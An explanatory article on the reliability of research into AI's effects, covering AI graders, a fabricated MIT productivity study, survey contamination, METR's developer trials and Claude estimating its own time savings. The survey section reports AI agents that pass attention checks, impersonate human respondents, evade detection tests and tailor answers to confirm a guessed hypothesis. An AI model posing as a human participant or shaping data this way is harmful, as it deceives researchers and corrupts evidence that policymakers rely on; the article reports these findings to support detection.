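# Can evidence about AI's effects be trusted when AI helps produce it?

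## How research on AI's effects is made, and where AI enters it

Research on the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) measures what changes when people, firms and schools use AI systems, and how those systems behave. Since late 2022, most of it has been about large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. These programs learn from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write prose and code, and carry out longer tasks on their own. Employers, schools and governments use the research to decide what to buy, allow or forbid.

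Research on AI's effects falls into three areas. Productivity research measures how much faster or better people work with AI. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) is an experiment on whether AI shrinks the performance gap between people with more and less schooling. Most such experiments are short, and the OECD's review of them, *The effects of generative AI on productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship*, lists long-term effects on businesses among the gaps in the research. Education research tests whether students learn more with AI. *StudentBench* (2026) compared how much 2,383 people improved on questions from the GRE, a graduate school admission test, with an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. Safety research examines whether AI systems do harm or help people do it, for example whether a chatbot helps someone without laboratory training get further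 with a dangerous biological procedure.

That last question, like the economists' one, is about uplift, which means how much better or faster people do a task with AI than without it. Economists usually hope the uplift is large, while biosecurity specialists usually hope it is zero.

### The statistics behind a finding

People who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. They may be younger, keener on technology or already better at the job, so simply comparing users with non-users mixes these differences with the AI's effect. In a randomised trial, researchers avoid this problem by deciding by chance who gets the AI, so that on average the groups are alike in everything else, including things nobody recorded.

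The comparison group is the people or tasks in a study that are meant to go without AI. What they get instead determines which question the study can answer. In *StudentBench*, comparison with people who had no tutor shows whether AI tutoring helps at all, and comparison with people who had a human tutor shows whether AI can stand in for one. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a randomised trial with 165 students in five UK secondary schools, also compared AI tutoring with human tutoring.

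The effect size is how large the measured effect is, as a percentage change or in standard deviations. A standard deviation describes how widely scores spread around their average; for bell-shaped data about two thirds of scores lie within one standard deviation of it. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Chapter 6*, of the handbook of Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, give a small illustrative table that will do for an example. In it, 25 people who received some intervention average 32.1 points, and 22 people who did not average 28.3. Call the intervention an AI tutor and the points a test score. The gap is 3.8 points, or 13% of the comparison group's average. The table's figures imply a spread, across both groups, of about 4.64 points. Dividing the gap by the spread gives the standardised mean difference:

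(32.1 − 28.3) ÷ 4.64 ≈ 0.82

This number appears in papers as SMD, d or g. Hedges' g includes a small-sample correction, which lowers the value here to 0.81. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average tutored student did better than about 79% of the comparison group.

Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare tests with different scales, but Higgins and colleagues point out that the spread depends on who took part. If the same 3.8-point gain had occurred among students whose abilities varied twice as much, the standardised mean difference would have been 0.41. A trial in one selective university can therefore produce double the effect size of a trial in ordinary schools, even when the gain in points is identical.

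Groups of 25 and 22 are small, and a different sample of students would have produced a different gap. The 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 1.1 to 6.5 points in this example, expresses that uncertainty. An open textbook's *Appendix* on fundamental statistics explains that if researchers repeated the study endlessly and computed an interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect, provided that all the calculation's assumptions hold. This does not mean that the true effect has a 95% chance of lying between 1.1 and 6.5 points, though people often read it that way.

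The proviso about assumptions matters a great deal for research on AI. Cochrane defines a bias as a systematic error, which can run in either direction and can be trivial or large enough to account for an entire finding. A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation, not for bias. If whoever marks the tests gives every tutored student three points too many, the interval moves up by three points but gets no wider, so it doesn't reveal the error.

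A meta-analysis is a statistical average of the results of many studies. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chapter 10* of the same handbook that it is usually a weighted average, in which each study's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error (the typical size of its chance error). Suppose a small study finds an effect of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.4, and a large one finds 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1. Their weights are 6.25 and 100, so the pooled effect is 0.24, whereas a simple average would be 0.5. The same arithmetic can be applied to bad studies, and Deeks and colleagues warn that a meta-analysis can mislead seriously when researchers pay too little attention to flaws inside the studies, differences between them, or publication bias, the distortion that arises when favourable or significant results are more likely to be published.

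### From recruitment to citation

Before a minister or manager quotes a finding, researchers recruit participants, measure outcomes, analyse the data and write a paper. Reviewers then judge the paper, and other researchers cite it and pool its results with those of similar studies. AI is now used in all of these stages.

AI enters research on its effects from the start. *More Parameters Than Populations* (2025), a review of language models in survey research, finds uses for them before, during and after data collection. Anthropic built a tool in which Claude conducts interviews, and used it to ask 1,250 professionals about AI in their work. Human researchers analysed the responses. AI can also enter a study without the researchers planning for it, when members of the comparison group quietly use a chatbot or survey participants paste the questions into one. This is contamination, which means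 that AI has entered a part of a study that the design assumes is free of it.

AI has the most influence over a study's result when it measures the outcome. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored every participant's answer, item by item, against a rubric, and the researchers added up the scores using weights they had fixed in advance. Two economics students then regraded a random tenth of the answers by hand. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) graded student essays more cautiously. Three or four people graded each essay without knowing whether its writer had been offered AI, and a language model graded it on the same rubric. The main analysis used the average of the human and AI scores, and separate checks used each alone. Safety researchers also rely on model graders, which are AI models that score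 or classify outputs, including those of other models.

How much researchers use AI for analysis varies by discipline. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists, of whom 81% had used AI in their research. Only 20% regularly used coding agents, which write and run analyses on their own, but the share was 39% among economists and 4% among education researchers. Productivity studies are therefore more likely than education studies to rest on code that an agent wrote. These figures probably overstate use across the professions as a whole, because Anthropic recruited people for a study that offered free access to Claude. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) describes a separate survey of 322 public policy researchers, of whom 84% used a general AI assistant and 29% used AI coding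 tools.

AI use is further along in the writing of papers. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, counted words that language models use unusually often and compared their frequency with the trend before ChatGPT. They estimate that 89% of open-access biomedical papers from December 2025 contained some AI-assisted writing or editing. In passages of equal length, the signs were about twice as common in discussion sections as in methods sections. The estimate assumes that people's own vocabulary would have followed the earlier trend, but some people have surely picked up these words from chatbots.

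Reviewers have adopted AI more slowly, or at least less uniformly. In a survey of roughly 1,600 researchers by the publisher Frontiers, over half said they had used AI for peer review, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026). In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran detection software on the reviews that one management journal received and found some AI writing in just over 30% of recent ones. These figures are reasonably consistent, since someone who has used AI for one review may not use it for every review. Some conferences now openly commission AI reviews. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas (2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, and judges the AI reviews' contribution meaningful.

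After studies are published, other researchers combine and cite them, and AI can enter at both steps. In *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, a post that the National Education Policy Center republished, the education scholar Ben Williamson relays the complaint that researchers have rushed to combine studies of AI in education, often with automated tools. Language models also sometimes invent references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that there were about 8,140 non-existent references in the biomedical archive PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. Most of the affected papers contain only a few, mixed in with real ones, which makes them hard to spot.

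### Three kinds of fault

A reader who distrusts a study of AI may have any of three complaints in mind, and they call for different checks.

Some errors in research come directly from using AI. A model can misgrade an essay, an agent can drop rows from a dataset, or a chatbot can make up a source. To find these errors, someone has to check the AI's work against the original essays, data or documents.

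Other problems arise when interested parties do the research. Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, which runs the mathematics platform, carried out the trial in five UK schools, so the makers tested their own product. This matters even if everyone involved is honest, because a company chooses which questions to ask, which version to test and which results to release, and outsiders may lack the data to repeat the work. Regrading the answers would not solve this, but independent access to the data and a public plan written before the trial would help.

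The remaining faults are common to fast-growing fields. Universities reward publication counts, and Gartenberg and colleagues note that submissions to their journal were climbing before ChatGPT existed. Williamson describes "fast science" in education, where many studies gave the ChatGPT group and the comparison group different teaching as well as different tools, so nobody can tell whether the teaching or the tool made the difference. Researchers could make the same mistake when studying a new textbook, with no chatbot or sponsor involved.

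One project can have several of these problems at once. Anthropic had Claude interview Claude users about AI, then used Claude-powered classifiers to sort their answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) uses the same survey as evidence on productivity. The classifiers could misread answers, which would be a problem with the use of AI. Anthropic also has an interest in what the survey finds. People who have given up on a product rarely answer a survey of its users, which is a weakness of customer surveys in general.

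### When the thing under study supplies the measurement

In research on AI, a language model often measures the outcome, and sometimes it is the same model the study is testing. A flaw in that model can then bias the finding about it, which sets faults of AI use apart from the other faults. A trial of a fever drug doesn't have this problem, because the thermometer works independently of the drug.

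Egami and Shin (2026) explain in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* that treating AI measurements as error-free can substantially bias a result even when more than 90% of them are right, because the errors are not random. Consider a hypothetical study in which an AI model grades 100 essays by students who had an AI tutor and 100 by students who did not. Half of each group deserves to pass, so the tutor made no difference. The model grades every comparison essay correctly, but it passes ten tutored students' essays that should have failed, because they contain polished phrasing the students picked up from the chatbot. It is right about 190 of the 200 essays, or 95%, yet the study will report a pass rate of 60% with the tutor and 50% without. The ten errors would have cancelled out if they had fallen evenly on both groups and in both directions.

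More data makes this problem worse. With 100 essays in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the ten-point gap runs from about −4 to 24, which includes zero, so a careful reader would not conclude that there is an effect. With 10,000 in each group, it runs from 8.6 to 11.4, which looks like firm proof of an effect that does not exist. The opposite error can also occur, since a grader that marks down chatbot-like prose would hide a real benefit.

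Sorting cases into groups carries a similar risk. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines studies that use a language model to classify cases as treated or untreated based on a text. When the outcome comes from the same text, the treated cases that the model misses are not random, and counting them as untreated distorts the comparison.

Using a second model to check the first is cheap, but it fails if both make the same mistake, and Egami and Shin note that some texts may be hard for every language model. A better test is to have people regrade a random sample without knowing which group each answer came from. Researchers can then check whether the AI's scores differ from the human scores by the same amount in both groups. Overall agreement between the human and AI scores, which was 95% in the invented case, doesn't show this.

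AI use is not by itself a reason to reject a study. If Holzwarth and colleagues are roughly right, a reader who refused every paper with AI-assisted prose would have little recent biomedical research left, and using a chatbot to smooth a discussion section does not change the effect size. Gartenberg and colleagues, whose editorial is critical of AI writing, disclose that they used AI to outline sections, find phrasing and write the code for their figures. Human graders are not automatically reliable either. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* excluded 23 of them for failing a comprehension check. A model at least applies one rubric to thousands of answers without getting tired.

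So it matters where AI entered the research, whether its mistakes could affect the result, and who checked its work. Readers can only find this out if authors disclose it, and disclosure rules are still patchy. In the survey that PolicyViz describes, 91% of the policy researchers wanted clearer standards for disclosing AI use, and nearly four in ten worked at institutions with no formal AI policy.

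## Checking the data and the comparison group

Disclosure helps only if the data are what the researchers describe. A reader can ask whether the data exist, whether people produced them, and whether the comparison group worked without AI before considering the graders or statistics.

### Do the data exist?

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper titled "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation". It described a randomised trial at a large, unnamed American company, which had supposedly given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for inventing materials. Toner-Rodgers reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, counted as new prototypes. Most experiments on AI at work are short, so a trial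 that followed a whole laboratory from ideas to prototypes seemed to fill a gap in the evidence.

Two of MIT's best-known economists praised the work. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize, called it "fantastic", and David Autor said he was "floored". Newspapers and *Nature* covered it, and the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service cited it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

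*An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a Wall Street Journal article by Dugan and Lahart, traces the doubts to Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who wrote to Acemoglu and Autor in January 2025. Elkan thought the tool was too good for when the company had supposedly introduced it. He knew of only two American materials companies with large numbers of scientists, 3M and Corning, and could not see why either would keep such a success secret. Later that month Corning filed a complaint about a web domain that contained its name, and the UN agency handling the dispute found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. In February Acemoglu and Autor took the case to MIT's disciplinary committee.

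MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (16 May 2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", and it asked the repository hosting the paper to mark it as withdrawn. Privacy law kept MIT from publishing its review's findings, so the public record is incomplete. Toner-Rodgers told fellow students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them, after the company wanted to pull out. Corning and 3M both told the Journal that they had neither run such an experiment nor shared data with him. Dugan and Lahart also found that the scientists worked in 421 teams in an April 2024 draft but 221 in a September draft. They write that he appears to have invented the entire study.

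Neither MIT nor the Journal reported any sign that Toner-Rodgers used AI to invent the data. He wrote in the paper that he had used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 to classify the scientists' tasks, but that is a routine use. As far as anyone has reported, no AI company paid for the work. The case is best understood as a fault of a fashionable field, where demand for data on AI was high and a striking result spread faster than anyone could check it.

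The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by a writer trained in materials science, lists several warning signs that readers might have noticed earlier. Hardly any company employs a thousand people to discover materials, and even fewer spread them across metals, polymers and biomaterials. The paper relied on a difficult technique for comparing crystal structures but gave almost no detail on how an economics student had carried it out. Another post, *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted, is possibly fraudulent*, adds that the experiment had supposedly begun in 2020, years before the paper's only author started his PhD. A company that ran such a trial would normally publish it or keep it private, so handing everything to one student would be strange.

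Both posts also mention how clean the results were. Materials, patents, prototypes, quality and novelty all rose by statistically significant amounts. Real trials are usually messier. Suppose a tool truly improves five outcomes, and the trial is large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting each improvement. If the outcomes vary independently, all five will reach significance only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With ten such outcomes, all ten would reach significance in about one trial in nine. Related outcomes tend to rise together, which makes uniformly significant results more common than this, so clean results are a reason to check the data more closely but aren't proof of a problem on their own.

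These signs are easier to see in hindsight. The BS Detector's author admits skipping the paper when it came out because it seemed unsurprising that scientists with AI tools would get more done. The paper had also reached the revision stage at the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, so at least one round of expert review had not stopped it.

In this case the error made AI look more useful, and no statistical correction can repair it. The precision reported for invented data is also invented, but a meta-analysis gives precise studies the most weight, so a large fabricated trial could outweigh a dozen small genuine ones. The only remedy is to remove the study and then look for conclusions that relied on it.

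Without access to a company's laboratory, a reader can still find out whether anyone besides the author has handled the raw data, whether the company has confirmed that the trial took place, and whether the researchers registered a plan before it began. If the company insists on anonymity, a journal editor could still contact it in confidence. Public data are better still because anyone can redo the analysis.

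### Did people give the answers?

Data collected from real participants can still include answers generated by AI. Many studies recruit participants through online platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pay people small sums to fill in surveys or do short tasks. Some of those people now use chatbots to produce their answers.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, complain that researchers use "AI contamination" to describe very different practices. A person may ask a chatbot for help with an answer, or give an AI agent the link to a survey and have it complete the whole thing. The most worrying possibility is an agent that holds its own account on a survey platform and takes part in study after study with no human involved. Each practice needs different evidence, because an agent that can complete one survey may still fail to keep up a false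 identity on a platform that tracks its members' devices and past behaviour. The distinction between these practices is sound, although one of the five critics works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it.

There is little doubt that agents can complete a survey convincingly. Researchers have long relied on attention checks, questions that any careful reader will get right, such as an instruction to pick a particular option. The political scientist Sean Westwood built an agent on OpenAI's o4-mini model that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, 2025). When a question asked humans to type one thing and language models another, the agent gave the human answer every time. Panda, Chona and colleagues got similar results from three small, freely downloadable models that ran on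 a single computer (*The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, 2026). Over 600 runs on a test survey, all three passed every embedded attention check. A study whose only safeguard is attention checks therefore has almost no protection against agents.

How often this happens has to be measured separately from whether AI can do it. The most careful estimate for agents comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, who first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people they had watched take the survey in person. Some of the tests were useless because more than 16% of real people failed them. Without that human baseline, a researcher would have mistaken those failures for evidence of bots. Zhang and colleagues kept five tests that people almost always passed and commercial AI agents often failed.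 Only 2.4% of the people observed in person failed at least one of the five, while every commercial agent working from simple instructions did.

They then ran the survey on seven online platforms. On Prolific, 6.0% of respondents failed at least one test, statistically indistinguishable from the in-person group. The figure was 41.0% on Mechanical Turk, which they reached through the recruitment company CloudResearch, and between 8.6% and 19.6% on the other five platforms. Some failures may come from people at home who pasted text or looked things up, and some agents could have passed. An agent that an expert designed with full knowledge of the tests was never caught. It cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so using it would be unprofitable at that price, but the price of running agents could fall.

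Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, in which Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders examine the tool. Both objections are fair, but Zhang and colleagues used other methods and also found few signs of agents on Prolific and many more on Mechanical Turk, so Prolific's financial stake probably does not explain the pattern.

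People who consult a chatbot are harder to count than agents. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, who either admitted to using AI or copied and pasted in a way that suggested it. They could not confirm any individual case. Four in ten of the Mechanical Turk participants came from closely related internet addresses, which suggests organised survey-taking as well as chatbot use.

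Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observed behaviour more directly in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them by time with 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions, with no detectable rise over the period, and 21 workers accounted for 64% of the cases. An AI model classified the submissions, and when people checked 100 of them, agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 1% could be too low, because three quarters of these workers also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because the researchers selected regular ChatGPT users.

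| Study | What counted as a sign of AI | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing any of five detection tests | 6.0% of respondents | 41.0% of respondents |
| Xu and Malkin | Suspicious pasting, or admitting AI use | 8% of participants | 83.7% of participants |
| Prolific-funded study, described by Retraction Watch | A flag from Prolific's own tool | Under 1% of responses, across 12 companies | About 16% of responses |
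| Sehgal and colleagues | ChatGPT output that contributed to an answer | 1% of submissions | Not studied |

The figures measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. Still, where a study recruited its participants matters much more than whether it was run online. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, but papers based on its data will stay in circulation for years.

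Asking participants whether they used AI is a poor substitute for observing them. Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, and 11% said they had ever used AI to help with a study. The estimate was 14% in a second group, whose individual answers were hidden because they reported only how many statements on a list were true of them. Yet among the regular ChatGPT users whose histories the researchers could read, 68% had used AI for a study at least once. About 63% of the surveyed workers were also regular users, so if they behaved the same way, the true share would be at least 43%. The comparison is rough because the observed workers averaged over 1,700 submissions each, which gave them many chances to use AI at least once, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

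Rules against using AI don't help much either. Researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 such submissions that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions plainly forbade AI, and the researchers paid for all 60. A statement in a methods section that participants agreed not to use AI is therefore weak evidence that they didn't.

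AI-written answers can shrink or inflate a measured effect. They dilute it if they are unrelated to what the experiment varied. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which 10% assistance shrank an effect of 0.40 standard deviations to 0.36, which is what happens if a tenth of the sample shows no effect (0.9 × 0.40). In another simulation they cite, AI assistance in only 4.4% of responses inflated the result by 2.3 percentage points. Westwood found that his agent could guess a researcher's hypothesis and supply data to confirm it, so contamination can also produce the result the researcher expects.

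Surveys about AI can overstate approval of it, because people who answer with AI probably think better of it than others do. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to complete online surveys with AI. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. When the researchers excluded everyone who had failed a detection test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which removed about three quarters of the gap. But 1.22 may be too low, because some of the excluded respondents may have been real people who used a chatbot and sincerely saw nothing wrong with it. Dropping them would make the public look more disapproving than it is, so a careful study would report both averages.

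Open-ended answers change differently. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected AI answers had a median length of 31 words, compared with 12 for the others. They also covered four themes where a typical human answer covered one, and they resembled each other more. One question asked how drone operators should handle their data. Requests to delete it appeared in 29.6% of the human answers but only 11.1% of the suspected AI answers. A researcher reading these replies would see richer data than usual and might not notice that requests for deletion had become rarer.

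Screening catches some AI-assisted survey responses. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that software for detecting machine-written text spots simple AI use but does little better than chance against agents that imitate a whole respondent. Checking how respondents behaved worked better. When Xu and Malkin blocked copy and paste, fewer people on Mechanical Turk seemed to use AI, but 29.4% of responses were of low quality, such as a bare "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. The most trustworthy studies name their platform and dates, use tests that the researchers have tried on real people, and show the result with and without the suspicious responses.

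### Did the comparison group work without AI?

If participants in the comparison group secretly use chatbots, an experiment on AI's benefits ends up comparing AI with AI. A low average rate of secret use offers little reassurance, because people turn to chatbots most for the tasks that productivity experiments often involve. Xu and Malkin cite an estimate that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarise a text.

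METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied experienced programmers doing their own work. In its first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 open-source developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Every developer therefore worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers could not distort the comparison.

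Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The slowdown was measured with the tools of February to June 2025, used by people who knew their projects very well, so it doesn't measure the effect of current AI. The gap between what these people believed and what was measured is more relevant today. They were skilled and were judging their own recent work, yet on average they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. That is a reason to be wary of any survey in which workers report how much time AI saves them, though it doesn't show that all such reports are too high by the same amount.

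METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the estimate was a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so chance alone could account for either speedup.

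METR warns against relying on these numbers, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would forbid it for half their tasks. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

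Suppose a developer has 1,000 hours of work, measured by how long it would take without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 700 of those hours and 60% on the other 300. If the developer submits only the first kind of work to the study, the measured saving is 10%. Across all the work, AI saves 70 hours on the first part and 180 on the second, so the true saving is 250 hours, or 25%.

Randomisation doesn't prevent this error, because chance only divides the tasks that reach the study. Nor would more tasks help, since the estimate would settle ever more precisely on 10%. The general formula is simple:

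true saving = (share submitted × saving on submitted tasks) + (share withheld × saving on withheld tasks)

A study observes how much time AI saves on the tasks developers submit, but not how much it would have saved on the tasks they withhold. METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld at least some tasks, and METR thinks that only a minority of tasks were affected. If the new recruits held back a fifth of their work, and AI would have halved the time it took, their true saving would be about 13% instead of 4%. If AI would have saved the same proportion of time on the withheld tasks as on the others, the true saving would still be 4%.

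METR released its data, which allowed outsiders to reanalyse it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, put the speedup at 6% across the whole sample. Before each task was assigned, developers had estimated how long it would take with and without AI. The speedup was 12% on tasks where they expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This fits METR's explanation, since the tasks people most wanted to do with AI seemed to gain more. TFD then assumed that half the developers and tasks were missing and that their gains would have been similar to the biggest in the data, which raised the estimate to about 20%. TFD chose those assumptions to favour a large speedup and does not offer the result as a best guess, but it gives a sense of how far missing work could change the estimate.

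The second trial had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. If they abandoned the slowest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it is. Others ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, and struggled to say how long each task had taken.

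METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower limit on the true speedup for these developers. That seems right for the withheld tasks, but a programmer who has used AI every day for a year may have become slower without it. Comparing that person's work with and without AI would then overstate the speedup relative to never having used AI.

In METR's trials, the researchers knew which tasks were meant to be done without AI. Researchers often have less control in a workplace or school, where the comparison group may use AI on personal accounts. Suppose AI cuts task time by 20%, and a company gives it to half its staff. 95% of that half use it, as do 30% of the comparison group. The first group saves 19% of its time on average (0.95 × 20), and the comparison group saves 6% (0.30 × 20). The researchers would therefore measure an effect of 13 percentage points, although using AI saves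 20%.

Unlike withheld tasks, this dilution can be corrected if researchers record who actually used AI. They divide the measured effect by the difference in use between the groups:

13% ÷ (0.95 − 0.30) = 20%

The uncertainty grows by the same factor, so an interval of 5% to 21% becomes about 8% to 32%. The correction also assumes that being offered AI affects people only by getting them to use it. Even if that's true, the estimate applies only to people who used AI because they were offered it. Employees who would have found a chatbot anyway may gain more from it, and the experiment can't measure how much more.

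The two errors can occur together. If the developer in the earlier example withholds the most promising 30% of the work, and use is diluted as it was at the company, the measured saving will be 6.5%, when the true saving is 25%. Correcting for dilution raises the estimate only to 10%.

Both errors make AI look less useful than it is. This may make an employer more cautious about buying a tool, but in a safety trial it gives false reassurance. If a trial tests whether a chatbot helps novices with dangerous biology, and the comparison group uses one too without the researchers knowing, the measured uplift will be too small and the model will seem safer than it is. Researchers who find no uplift should therefore report how they kept the comparison group from using AI, and how many people in it used AI anyway.

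Both problems are likely to get worse as more people depend on AI, and each of METR's proposed remedies has a drawback. Paying more for shorter, more intensive experiments might persuade people to accept the restriction, but the experiments would cost more and cover less of their work. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding their own, but researchers would then be studying work that nobody had chosen to do. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would reduce the incentive to pick tasks, but even fewer enthusiasts would agree to take part. METR also plans to study records of what developers do with AI agents in ordinary work. Those records have no comparison group, so a person or a model has to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI.

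## When AI estimates how much time AI saves

To work out how much time AI saves in ordinary work, researchers have begun to use a language model. The model reads a record of the work and estimates how long a skilled person would have taken alone, and the researchers divide this estimate by the time the person spent:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time with AI

A factor of 5 means the work took a fifth as long, which is a saving of 80% (1 − 1/5). When the saving is already large, a small increase in it raises the factor a lot. For example, a rise in the saving from 80% to 90% doubles the factor from 5 to 10.

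The main example is Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), which covers 100,000 conversations on the company's chat service. For each one, Anthropic asked Claude how many hours a competent professional with the right skills, background information and tools would need for the same tasks. It also asked Claude to estimate how many minutes the user had spent, based on the messages, the time needed to read the replies and realistic typing speeds. Claude did the work and estimated how long it took with and without its help, and nobody measured either time.

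By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%. The saving was 20% for checking diagnostic images and about 95% for compiling information from reports. In some conversations about planning a curriculum, users finished in 11 minutes what Claude estimated would take 4.5 hours without AI. Anthropic also used the savings to project that AI could raise US labour productivity by 1.8% a year, so that projection depends on whether Claude's estimates are right.

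### How good are the estimates?

Anthropic first tested whether rewording the question changed Claude's estimates. It replaced "employee with appropriate skills" with "skilled professional", for example, and ran each version on 1,800 conversations. The estimates from different versions correlated at 0.89 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Anthropic calculated this on a logarithmic scale, so a difference between 10 and 20 minutes counts as much as one between 10 and 20 hours.

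The check shows that the wording hardly matters, but it can't show that the estimates are accurate. If Claude's estimates were double the true time for every task under both versions of the question, the two sets of estimates would still correlate perfectly.

The second check was more demanding. Anthropic gave Claude the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects whose developers had tracked their time. On a log scale, Claude's estimates correlated with the tracked times at 0.46, and the developers' own estimates at 0.67. Anthropic calls Claude's estimates "only slightly worse" than the developers'. That is a fair description of how well each ranked the tasks (0.44 against 0.50), but it is generous on the log scale, where Claude's estimates account for about 21% of the variation and the developers' for about 45%. Showing Claude ten tasks with their tracked times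 raised the log correlation only to 0.48 and made the ranking worse.

The developers knew the code and Claude had only a short description, so Claude may do better when it can read a whole conversation. But the check covered only software, and Anthropic reports no test of the other estimate, how many minutes users spent.

A correlation also doesn't show whether estimates are too high or too low overall. Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, with an overall tendency to overestimate. These errors make AI look too useful for short tasks and not useful enough for long ones. They also make tasks look more alike than they are, which weakens comparisons between occupations.

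### Two ordinary errors together

A task that matches the headline figures would take 90 minutes alone and 18 minutes with AI, a saving of 80%. But if the person would really have needed only 45 minutes alone, and spent another 15 minutes checking and correcting the result after closing the chat, the true time with AI is 33 minutes and the saving is 27% (1 − 33/45).

| Time without AI | Time with AI | Saving | Time savings factor |
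|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 18 minutes | 80% | 5.0 |
| 45 minutes | 18 minutes | 60% | 2.5 |
| 90 minutes | 33 minutes | 63% | 2.7 |
| 45 minutes | 33 minutes | 27% | 1.4 |

Either error alone would leave a saving of at least 60%. Together they remove most of the saving, and another 12 minutes of checking would eliminate the rest.

Both errors are plausible. Errors of a factor of two are normal for this method, as METR's results below show. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude can't see what users do after a conversation ends, and that time spent refining the output elsewhere would reduce the true savings. Checking the output can also take a long time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. Presumably many of them read only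 part of it, which saves time now but may create more work for somebody later.

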